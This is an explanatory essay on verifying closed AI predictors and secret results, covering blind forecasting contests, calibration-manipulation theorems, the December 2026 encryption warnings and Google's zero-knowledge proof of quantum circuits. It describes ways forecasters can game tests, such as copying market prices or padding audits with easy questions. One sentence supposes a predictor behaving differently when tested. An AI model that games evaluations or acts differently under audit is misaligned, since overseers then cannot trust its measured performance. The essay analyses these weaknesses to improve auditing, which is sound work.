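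That round also showed where the methods fail. For every single-domain protein, the assessors found that at least one group had predicted the overall fold correctly, but complexes of several proteins were much harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the complexes were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. A developer choosing its own examples would have little reason to emphasize such cases, but CASP made antibodies and other immune complexes a separate category in 2026.

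The results of the 2026 round came out at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and immune complexes, with a system that runs several prediction engines and picks the best result (Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The supercomputer centre itself reported these wins, but CASP publishes every prediction and score, so rivals can check them. A first place doesn't show how often the winner was right, which a biologist working on antibodies would want to know.

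CASP is not completely independent of the companies it tests. John Jumper of DeepMind sits on its scientific advisory board, along with several academics who work on structure prediction. According to a post on the Rosetta@home forum, Moult told the news site STAT in 2025 that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about a year. These ties are a reason to keep the assessors separate from the board, but there is little reason to doubt the scores, since anyone can compare a submitted model with the published structure.

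### Earthquakes

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, founded in 2007, grew out of a California test that began in 2006. Seismologists agree on a region, a grid, a minimum magnitude and an official earthquake catalogue, then wait for earthquakes to occur, so nobody has to pick the questions.

In the Californian test, forecasters stated how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more they expected in each of 7,682 map cells over five years. Lee and colleagues (2011) counted 31 such earthquakes in 22 cells. One was a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico, and 16 of the others were associated with it. The thousands of forecasts could therefore be tested against only about 15 separate events.

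The collaboratory checks whether each forecast was roughly right about the number, locations and sizes of earthquakes, then compares forecasts by the probability each gave to what happened. One of the most successful Californian forecasts, by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, assumed that larger earthquakes would strike where small ones had been frequent. Small earthquakes are common enough to map in detail, so the forecast had much more data to work with.

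A closed model could have entered that first test, because entrants submitted only a table of numbers. For forecasts that change daily, the collaboratory has asked developers for the program itself and run it at a testing centre without their help. This guarantees that the model stays the same throughout the test, but developers have to trust the centre with their code. The Californian forecasters published their methods, so the test doesn't show how seismologists would respond if a secret model succeeded.

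### Weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) started the AI Weather Quest in August 2025. Every week, teams forecast temperature, pressure and rainfall around the world for two later weeks, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each place, they assign probabilities to five bands, from unusually low to unusually high, each covering a fifth of past years. A forecast scores zero if it is no better than giving every band 20%, and higher scores are better.

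Scoring above zero, which means beating historical averages, is harder than it sounds. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than those averages after about ten days. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five models scored above zero at both lead times in autumn 2025, and seven did in winter.

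The MicroDuet system led in both seasons. In autumn it came first for every variable and lead time, ahead of 34 teams and the corrected physics-based models of six government agencies (*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026)). But MicroDuet works by correcting ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, so it depends on them. The best model that learned from past data alone beat ECMWF's physics model reliably only on rainfall.

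ECMWF invites teams to describe their models but does not require it. Talib and colleagues list four models with no description among the roughly 40 that completed a season, and those four still received scores. Each team may enter up to three models, and the published charts show each team's best, which gives an advantage to teams that entered more than one. Under the rules, competitors "should only make minimal model changes" during a season, but ECMWF cannot easily enforce this because the teams run the models themselves.

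ECMWF's position is awkward because it runs the contest, produces the weather record used for scoring and enters its own models. Some participants reported trouble reproducing the official evaluation data. However, an outside team beat ECMWF's entries in both seasons, and ECMWF releases the submitted forecasts so that others can check the scores.

ECMWF's researchers have already used that archive in place of access to a model. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) compares a new system with FuXi-S2S, a leading Chinese model, using forecasts submitted to the contest under the name Fengshun instead of rerunning FuXi-S2S. The researchers had to trust the China Meteorological Administration that Fengshun was FuXi-S2S, but they did not have to trust it about how well the model had performed. If the developer of a closed model entered it in the contest, rivals could make the same comparison.

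### World events

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict politics, economics, conflict and other public events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that collects questions every night from nine sources and samples from them. Half the questions now come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A template generates the other half from public data, for example by asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Since March 2026 the main measure has been the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale from 0 to 100%. Always guessing even odds would score 50%, and perfect foresight would score 100%. The conversion does not change the rankings, as the forecasting company Good Judgment explains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

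Entrants to ForecastBench receive 500 questions every two weeks and have 24 hours to answer, which leaves little time to do the work by hand. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, say that entrants do not have to make their code public. The organisers publish each set of forecasts after a day, start grading after 14 days and rank the system after 50 days.

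In 2024, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) clearly beat the best language model, which did about as well as the median public forecast for each question. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the closest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

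Entrants disclosed very little. Cassi has described its method in outline, another company calls its design proprietary, and some teams on the leaderboard are anonymous. But the critics did not complain about this secrecy. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all dated from 2024. The newest AI systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for the difficulty of the questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

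Dominus (2026) raised another objection in *The Copier Line* after reanalysing the public data. Entrants can see the current market price for the market questions, so a system could score well by copying it. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site had done worse than the price and none had demonstrably beaten it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. The original rules also gave an entrant the crowd's forecast for any market question it failed to answer. Systems were supposed to answer every question, but one that skipped all the market questions would have outscored most of its competitors on them.

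Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoided the problem of old human forecasts by running a live contest in summer 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and many AI systems answered the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals as a team beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. Together, the two programmes are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this kind. Neither programme shows that they do so on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the skills that still need testing.

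### How much evidence each test produces

| Test | Predictions per round | Wait for answers | What a developer must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP, 2024 | Models of more than 150 structures | Up to several months | An abstract |
| Californian earthquake test | 7,682 map cells, with 31 earthquakes | Five years | The forecast only |
| AI Weather Quest | Six global forecasts a week for each model | About four to five weeks | The forecasts; a description is optional |
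| ForecastBench | 500 questions every two weeks | From two weeks to several years | The forecasts only |

The raw counts overstate the evidence, as the earthquakes in Mexico show. A global weather forecast covers thousands of places, but neighbouring places share the same weather, and a 13-week season has only 13 outcomes for each variable and lead time. ForecastBench gets answers fastest, but Good Judgment points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that those skew towards the shortest horizons. Some of the original questions have ten-year horizons and won't resolve until 2034, when the systems that answered them will be long out of date.

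### Why these tests work, and where they would not

All four programmes have a source of answers that entrants do not control. Weather and markets produce answers constantly, but CASP has to ask experimenters for them. In 2022 experimenters offered 103 unpublished structures, and CASP used 98. The contest could not have run if those laboratories had posted their structures as soon as they had them.

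Each programme also has someone other than the entrant grade the predictions. CASP's assessors are the most clearly separate. ECMWF competes in its own contest, but this does limited harm because outsiders can recompute the scores. A public archive of predictions and outcomes can make up for an assessor who is not perfectly neutral, but without one, outsiders would have to trust even a neutral assessor.

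Finally, entrants accept the score and the baseline before they start. The baseline matters as much as the scoring formula. ECMWF also scored the best physics models, which makes MicroDuet's success more meaningful. ForecastBench's market results are less informative because hardly anyone beats the market price.

Some sciences lack the answers needed to grade a blind test. Very large earthquakes and pandemics are too rare, and nobody can quickly grade a forecast of the climate in 2100. Early drug discovery produces plenty of answers, but companies keep most of them private. A company that grades its model on its own unpublished experiments has a blind test but no neutral assessor. Several drug companies could solve this by giving a few hundred unpublished measurements to an organisation like CASP, which already asks for structures from drug design projects.

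In other sciences, experts disagree about what counts as a success, as A-Lab's developers and critics did over the same X-ray patterns. The organizers of a contest to predict new materials would first have to agree on how much evidence shows that a material is new. Historians studying why a war began have a harder problem, because no later observation will provide an answer against which to score their explanations.

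Clinical trials may be the best candidate for a new programme. Researchers register each trial and the main outcome it will measure in advance, and hundreds of trials report every year. A developer could submit sealed probabilities for every trial due to finish in a given year, including trials of its own drugs, and a university group could grade them as the results came out. The main weakness is that some trials report late or never, and those may well be the ones that failed.

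## Can an uninformed forecaster pass a calibration test?

Yes, an uninformed forecaster can sometimes pass with almost no effort. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can learn from her which days to take an umbrella.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, describe a case in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another always says 50%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25 respectively, a difference due entirely to resolution.

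The forecaster who always says 30% only needs to know the town's long-run rate of rain to pass the calibration test. A cleverer forecaster can pass without knowing even that.

### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about what causes them.

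She needs the randomness. If she follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather can make it rain whenever her forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. It would then rain on every day she forecasts a 40% chance, for example, and all her forecasts would be off by at least 50 percentage points.

If the forecaster randomises, her opponent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he has to choose today's weather before he sees today's forecast. Foster and Vohra's survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof that this is enough for her to pass the test. The proof treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. The forecaster can choose only from certain probabilities, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and her loss is her calibration error.

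Suppose first that the opponent must reveal his plan in advance, including the odds of any random choices. Each morning, the forecaster can work out the chance of rain under his plan and round it to the nearest number she is allowed to say. Over many days, it rains about as often as she says it will.

The minimax theorem covers games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It implies that if both players may randomise, neither gains from hearing the other's plan first. Since the forecaster can keep her error small against any plan she knows, she must also have a single random strategy that keeps it small against every plan, and she could use that strategy in a town she has never visited.

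These strategies work by correcting past errors. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example. The auditor compares only the average forecast with the overall share of wet days. The forecaster says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever her past forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. The sum of her forecasts never differs from the number of wet days by more than half a day, so after 200 days her average is within a quarter of a percentage point of the truth. An auditor who looked separately at the days she gave 100% would soon catch her, but Foster and Vohra's strategy passes that check too.

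Auditors could also check calibration on particular kinds of days. If the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, a constant forecast of 50% looks right overall, and on odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so checking only those days would expose the forecast as uninformed. Even so, the survey describes a later theorem under which an uninformed forecaster can eventually be calibrated on every set of days that a computer program could pick out from the past weather.

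However, an ignorant forecaster can need many forecasts to become well calibrated. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration* (2026), the classic guarantee is that the total calibration error over T forecasts grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. Ignoring constant factors, this limits the average error to 10 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1 point after a million. Later work has improved the exponent, but the guarantee is still weak for an audit of 200 predictions. An ignorant forecaster would usually do better than the guarantee, because real weather does not react to her forecasts. She could often pass by repeating the average so far.

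### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that a very large class of other tests has the same weakness as calibration. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of outcomes, and anyone who states the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes, by using a suitable random strategy to choose forecasts.

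The proof uses the same game. If the opponent revealed his plan, the forecaster could state the true probabilities, and she would pass the test. By the minimax argument, she can do as well without knowing the plan.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example of how little a forecaster needs to know to pass a test. Suppose an auditor's benchmark is that each of the next ten days has an independent 50% chance of rain, and a forecaster passes if she gave the actual ten-day sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. She picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, declares it impossible, and divides its benchmark probability equally among the other 1,023, making each slightly more likely than under the benchmark. She fails only if the sequence she ruled out occurs, so she has about a 99.9% chance of passing.

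Keeping the test secret does not help much, since an uninformed forecaster can treat it as a random mixture of the tests she might face. Using a proper scoring rule is not enough, because the auditor must still decide what counts as a good score. A Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone can expect if every day has an independent 30% chance of rain, but it is poor if a competent meteorologist could have predicted which days would be wet. Foster and Vohra conclude that scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters but cannot validate one forecaster against an unknown process.

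The theorem assumes that the verdict comes after finitely many outcomes, that the auditor rules out no process in advance, that the test judges one forecaster alone, and that the forecaster has unlimited computing power. Each reply drops one of these assumptions.

### Rivals, infinite tests and limited computers

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, consider two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. The auditor multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. Suppose the informed forecaster gives 90% to one outcome on each of 20 days, and that outcome happens on 18 of them, while the other forecaster always says 50%. The informed forecaster's product is then almost 1,600 times larger. The uninformed forecaster has no strategy that wins reliably whatever the true probabilities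 are. The auditor can also fix the length of the test in advance.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) compares two forecasters on the occasions when they disagree. If one repeatedly says 40% when the other says 30%, at least one must fail, because the event cannot happen both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions. A forecaster who knows the truth always passes in the long run, while an uninformed one fails under most possible truths.

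These guarantees are strongest when somebody in the contest knows the truth, and nobody knows the true probabilities for clinical trials. Feinberg and Stewart show that when no contestant knows the truth, a false expert who knows the others' strategies can still pass, and false experts who coordinate can pass together. So auditors who compare a closed predictor with an open one learn which did better on the test questions, but the winner could still be badly wrong.

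The developer also should not see the open model's answers first, because it could exploit them without knowing anything about the subject. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) analyses a simple way to do this. Whenever a rival forecasts 90%, the copier forecasts the share of the rival's earlier 90% forecasts that came true, say 82%. In the long run, the copier keeps the rival's resolution and removes its calibration error.

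Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, drop the time limit instead. Their forecaster must state a whole theory at the start, which gives a probability for each day after every possible history. For each theory, the auditor picks a set of infinite sequences that would be certain to include the real one if the theory were true, but that most other theories give no chance at all. For the theory "30% every day, independently", the set could be the sequences in which the share of wet days settles at exactly 30%. Under an extra axiom about infinite sets, the continuum hypothesis, they prove that some test of this kind defeats every random strategy. (Later work removed the need for that axiom.)

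A version of the test can reject a false theory in finite time, but it can never pass a true one, so it has little practical use. The auditor also needs the whole theory. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if the forecaster reveals only her forecast for the next day, she can again pass any test that reliably accepts the truth, even if the auditor has unlimited data. Shmaya extended the result to practically every test of such forecasts that anyone could define. These results are a reason to give outsiders query access to a closed predictor, since they could then find out what it would have predicted in situations that never arose.

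*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) limits the forecaster's computing power. In its test, the outcomes may spell out a large number followed by its prime factors. If the correct factors appear, the test fails anyone who had given them a very low probability. A forecaster who knows the process will almost always pass. An ignorant forecaster who could pass whatever happened would have an efficient method for factoring large numbers, and none is known for ordinary computers. The example is artificial and does not make ordinary calibration tests harder to cheat. Foster and Vohra take from it a useful warning to be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, which is the case whenever a large AI model passes a calibration test.

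### Sealed answers to questions that outsiders chose

Suppose the developer of a closed predictor seals all 200 answers before any outcome is known, and outsiders choose the questions. The predictor then gets no feedback, so it can't use Foster and Vohra's strategy. If either 20% or 80% of the events will happen, and the predictor doesn't know which, no list of answers is calibrated in both cases. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from day-by-day forecasting. In its version of the problem, the outcomes are independent and all arrive after the last prediction.

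Sandroni's theorem can still apply when the answers are sealed. The forecaster in Pomatto's example makes only one random choice, before the first day, so she could have sealed it. But she must be allowed to give a probability to each whole sequence. If auditors ask for one probability per question and treat the questions as independent, she cannot rule out a single sequence and leave the rest almost unchanged.

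Auditors can also require the predictor to beat the benchmark clearly, for example by giving the actual outcomes at least 20 times the probability that the benchmark gave them. If the benchmark is right, no strategy has more than a 1 in 20 chance of passing. Even an honest expert will then usually fail, because she has nothing to add to the benchmark. The test therefore breaks Sandroni's condition that the truth must always pass, but this matters little to users, who don't need a predictor that only repeats the base rate. Pomatto proves that the best tests generally have this form, where the benchmark is a hypothetical outsider who starts from vague beliefs. Stewart also finds that testing generally works if the auditor accepts a small chance, judged by the auditor's own prior beliefs, of failing a true expert.

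The answers still need to be sealed when the questions are drawn at random. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that an ignorant forecaster who answers one question at a time can manipulate a finite test, even when the order of the outcomes carries no information.

Outsiders should choose the questions because a developer could use easy ones to hide errors. Suppose a predictor makes 100 claims at 90% confidence and only 80 come true. If the developer adds 100 near-certain events and labels those 90% as well, about 180 of the 200 claims come true and the calibration looks perfect. The predictor could also hide errors this way with any easy questions on the outsiders' list. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) notes that existing calibration measures can reward strategic misreporting. A proper scoring rule penalises such misreporting.

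The format of the questions can also let an uninformed forecaster pass a calibration test. If every question has five possible answers and a forecaster gives each 20%, exactly one in five of its predictions comes true, whatever happens. The AI Weather Quest deals with this by giving that forecast a score of zero.

### Easy questions and untested ones

None of these precautions helps if the questions are too easy or too similar. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts forecast whether attempts to replicate five cancer studies would succeed. All five attempts failed. The experts' average Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Someone who knew no biology could have scored a perfect 0 by answering 0% every time, so a good score on these five questions would not have shown whether a forecaster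 was knowledgeable or just pessimistic.

Rare events cause the same problem in larger samples. If 1% of the drugs on a list cause a certain side effect, a predictor that assigns a 1% probability to every drug gets a Brier score of about 0.01. That score looks excellent, but the predictions do not help a doctor choose between the drugs. Auditors should therefore report how much a predictor improves on always predicting the base rate.

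Success on one kind of question may not carry over to another, even a closely related one, so testing forecasters on only one kind can lead people to trust them too much on the other. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* compared experts with an "unskilled" baseline forecaster. The median expert beat the baseline at predicting the number of American deaths by the end of 2020 in all five surveys that included the question. But the median expert did worse than the baseline at predicting new cases in the coming week in the first five surveys, and improved only later.

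Foster and Vohra point out that calibration describes past forecasts. Two predictors can give identical answers to all 200 questions in an audit and opposite answers to the next one. If the auditors drew the 200 at random from a year's registered clinical trials, the results are good evidence about the other trials registered that year. They are much weaker evidence about the first trial of a new kind of drug, and hardly any evidence about whether a drug taken now will prevent dementia in twenty years. The audit would be an even poorer guide to later performance if the predictor behaved differently when it was being tested.

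Developers could at least say in advance where their claims apply. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, design a test in which the expert must name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. If the possible theories are suitably restricted, an informed expert passes and an uninformed one cannot cheat. The developer of a closed predictor could similarly list the kinds of question on which it claims the predictor is calibrated, and auditors could sample from those. If the list left out disease outbreaks, a health ministry would know that the audit had not tested the predictor's forecasts of them.

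## Can a result be verified while its details stay secret?

A developer can sometimes prove that a secret method works, but has to state publicly what the method achieves. In December 2026 outsiders had neither a proof nor a clear statement of what closed AI models had discovered. Governments urged organisations to replace their encryption sooner because of the discoveries, but would not name the affected algorithms.

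### The warnings of December 2026

Much of the internet relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which do a similar job with shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so many organisations had already started moving to post-quantum standards such as ML-KEM.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA separately told the owners and suppliers of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). It asked them to find and remove several older methods, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. The NSA does not currently approve any of these methods for such networks,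 and it did not say that anyone had broken them.

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems.

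On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the post-quantum standards were unaffected and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. In July, CyberScoop had reported that Anthropic did not yet know how companies and governments should respond if a model found a flaw in widely used cryptography.

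### What outsiders could work out

Cryptographers who did not know the secret studied the wording of the NSA's guidance. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, noticed that the NSA wanted operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves but still allowed a larger curve and RSA for some purposes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

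Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about what the same list shows. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices even without a new attack. This is a good objection, because if the NSA would have published nearly the same list either way, the list is weak evidence about what the companies found.

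Other people relied on private sources. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. To them, an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ breaks a scheme, even though nobody could carry it out. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said it had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he soon retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Academic cryptographers mostly said nothing, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret.

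This uncertainty made little practical difference to many organisations because, as Hurst points out, they had to move to the new standards whichever old algorithm was weak. But a company whose equipment cannot run the new standards needs a stopgap. The NSA's guidance suggested that 3,072-bit RSA might serve, whereas Prince had told people to assume that RSA was affected. Secrecy also made panic possible. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to interpret the warnings. Soghoian feared that organisations would take down important systems by rushing the change.

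Outsiders had some reasons to believe the announcement. Both companies said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027 instead of several years later, which would be expensive to do for a false claim. Two governments also vouched for the discovery, but Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had checked it themselves or accepted the NSA's word. The companies also did not say whether they had found the same weakness, so the second finding may not confirm the first.

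A person can sometimes prove that a secret method works by using it. In 1535 the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won a contest by solving thirty cubic equations that a rival had set him, without revealing how. A company with a practical attack on encryption could break a test key that outsiders had generated. But if the attack is still too expensive to run, or needs a machine that nobody has built, the company cannot break the key and needs a different kind of proof.

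### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented these proofs in the 1980s, and they work for any claim whose ordinary proof somebody could verify, as Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*.

Suppose Alice claims to know a secret number x for which 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The secret is 7, because 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. Anyone could find it by trial here, but with suitable numbers hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method for ordinary computers would be fast enough. Alice can convince Bob that she knows x without telling him what it is:

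1. She picks a random number r from 0 to 10, say 9, and sends Bob the remainder of 2⁹ after division by 23, which is 6.
2. Bob tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, she tells him r, and he checks that 2⁹ leaves 6. If it lands tails, she tells him r + x, which is 16. She first subtracts 11 if the sum is 11 or more, so she says 5. (This is allowed because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1.) Bob checks that 2⁵ leaves the same remainder as 6 × 13. Both leave 9.

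Anyone who could answer both heads and tails could subtract one answer from the other to get x. A cheat who doesn't know x can therefore prepare for only one, so Bob catches her half the time. Over 20 rounds, with a new r each time, her chance of passing them all is less than one in a million.

Bob learns nothing about x, because each coin toss shows him only one number, r after heads or r + x after tails, and either number alone is random. He could even have written a convincing record of the whole conversation himself, by choosing the coin tosses first and working backwards.

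Bob does not have to be present. Alice can prepare all her rounds, hash the numbers she would have sent him, and use the digits of the hash as the coin tosses. This lets her publish a single proof for everyone. Since she could retry in private until she got convenient tosses, she needs more rounds, perhaps 128 instead of 20. The cryptographer David Wong points out that the digital signatures in everyday use are zero-knowledge proofs in which the prover and the checker never talk to each other.

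Newer systems can prove that a whole computer program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. A user privately enters 2 and 3, then publishes the answer, 5, with a zero-knowledge proof. Readers can confirm that the program ran and produced 5, but cannot tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The proof is valid, but it is not evidence of talent, because anyone can think of two numbers that add up to 5. How much such a proof should impress a reader depends on how hard it is to make its statement true.

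### Google's quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group used a system of this kind to announce a result it did not want to publish in full. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, 2026) estimated that a quantum computer would need about nine minutes and fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) to break one of the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum. That is nearly 20 times fewer qubits than in earlier estimates. Nobody has a machine of that size, so Google could not demonstrate the attack.

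The team withheld its circuits, the sequences of operations that the machine would perform. Researchers in the field, including this team in its earlier work on RSA, had normally published such details. But replacing weak encryption takes years, and Babbush and colleagues thought that a detailed plan could help attackers in the meantime. Keeping quiet would also have been risky, because people who overestimate the computing resources an attack needs may put off protecting themselves. And an unsupported warning could frighten the owners of cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on confidence. After talking to the US government, the team chose to publish the resource requirements with a zero-knowledge proof, as Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains.

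Google proved that it had a circuit for the most expensive step of the attack, which the full calculation repeats 28 times. The circuit uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, each of which engineers would build from many physical ones to correct errors. It performs at most 2.7 million of the costliest operations, and it gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. Google also published a hash of the circuit, so it cannot later claim to have meant another one. (A second proof covers a version with more qubits and fewer operations.)

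The checking program generates the test inputs from the circuit, much as Alice takes her coin tosses from a hash. Google could not choose tests to suit a faulty circuit, because any change to the circuit would change the tests. If a circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Even if the circuit were wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole attack would still succeed at least 99% of the time.

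The proof covers one step of the attack, not the nine-minute estimate for the whole. To calculate the total resources for a whole attack, readers also need the formula that Babbush and colleagues give, which uses standard methods and can be checked by experts. The estimate of half a million qubits and nine minutes also depends on assumptions about the hardware, such as how often it makes errors and how fast its control system reacts. These assumptions are reasonable for a larger version of Google's existing processors. But somebody deciding when to replace a key mainly wants to know when such a machine will exist, which can't be learned from a proof about a circuit.

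In April the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that Google's original software accepted. It claimed that a circuit could perform the same step with none of the resource-intensive operations, which was obviously false. The cryptography worked correctly and showed that Google's checking program accepted some secret input. But bugs in that program let a bad circuit get a good score, so its acceptance did not show that the circuit was as good as its score. Lean's kernel similarly accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of a bug.

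Google fixed its program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the program along with instructions for using it. The company concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust instead of removing it. Readers of the paper no longer have to take the physicists' word for the circuit, but they do have to trust a compiler, a proof system and a few thousand lines of code. (They also have to trust elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues concede that a large quantum computer could forge their proof.)

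### Why the secret did not last

Bischoff wrote in *Scientific American* that Google's secrecy had backfired. The first version of the proof could be used to support false claims, and the algorithm "remained secret for only a few days". She also objected that other researchers cannot build on a method they cannot see.

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, gives a longer period. On 1 June, about two months after the paper appeared, he congratulated André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria on being the first to match Google's circuits (Gidney, 2026, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*). Schrottenloher had read the team's earlier papers, one of which explained the main idea in a different context. According to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026), his smaller circuit needs slightly more qubits than Google's (1,192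 versus 1,175) but fewer resource-intensive operations (about 2.4 million versus 2.7 million).

Gidney had not expected the secret to survive the year, and he thinks future attempts at secrecy will fail too. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing, the number working on it could grow a hundredfold. People who know a solution exists can also search with more confidence. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concluded that "We should just publish openly."

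Ivezic agrees, and writes that Schrottenloher turned an unverifiable claim into a confirmed one. That undervalues Google's proof. Once Google had repaired its program, outsiders had strong evidence that the circuit existed, which is much more than the public had in December. Schrottenloher's work is even better evidence, because anyone can run his code without having to trust Google's. The secrecy also achieved very little, since a two-month delay hardly matters when nobody yet has a machine that could use the circuit.

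A delay could be worth more in the December case if defenders use it to replace weak algorithms. The AI companies also gave rivals less information to work from than Google, which had named the curve and the exact resources an attack would need. Still, everyone now knows there are weaknesses to find, and two companies have apparently found some independently. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too. Justin Drake, one of Gidney's co-authors, drew a different conclusion from the Google paper. He expects the best algorithms to stay unpublished from now on, according to *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*.

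### Would a proof have helped in December?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence for a statement, but not the statement. Google was willing to reveal which curve its circuit attacked and what resources the attack would need. In December the governments and companies wanted to hide that information too, so they could not simply have copied Google's approach.

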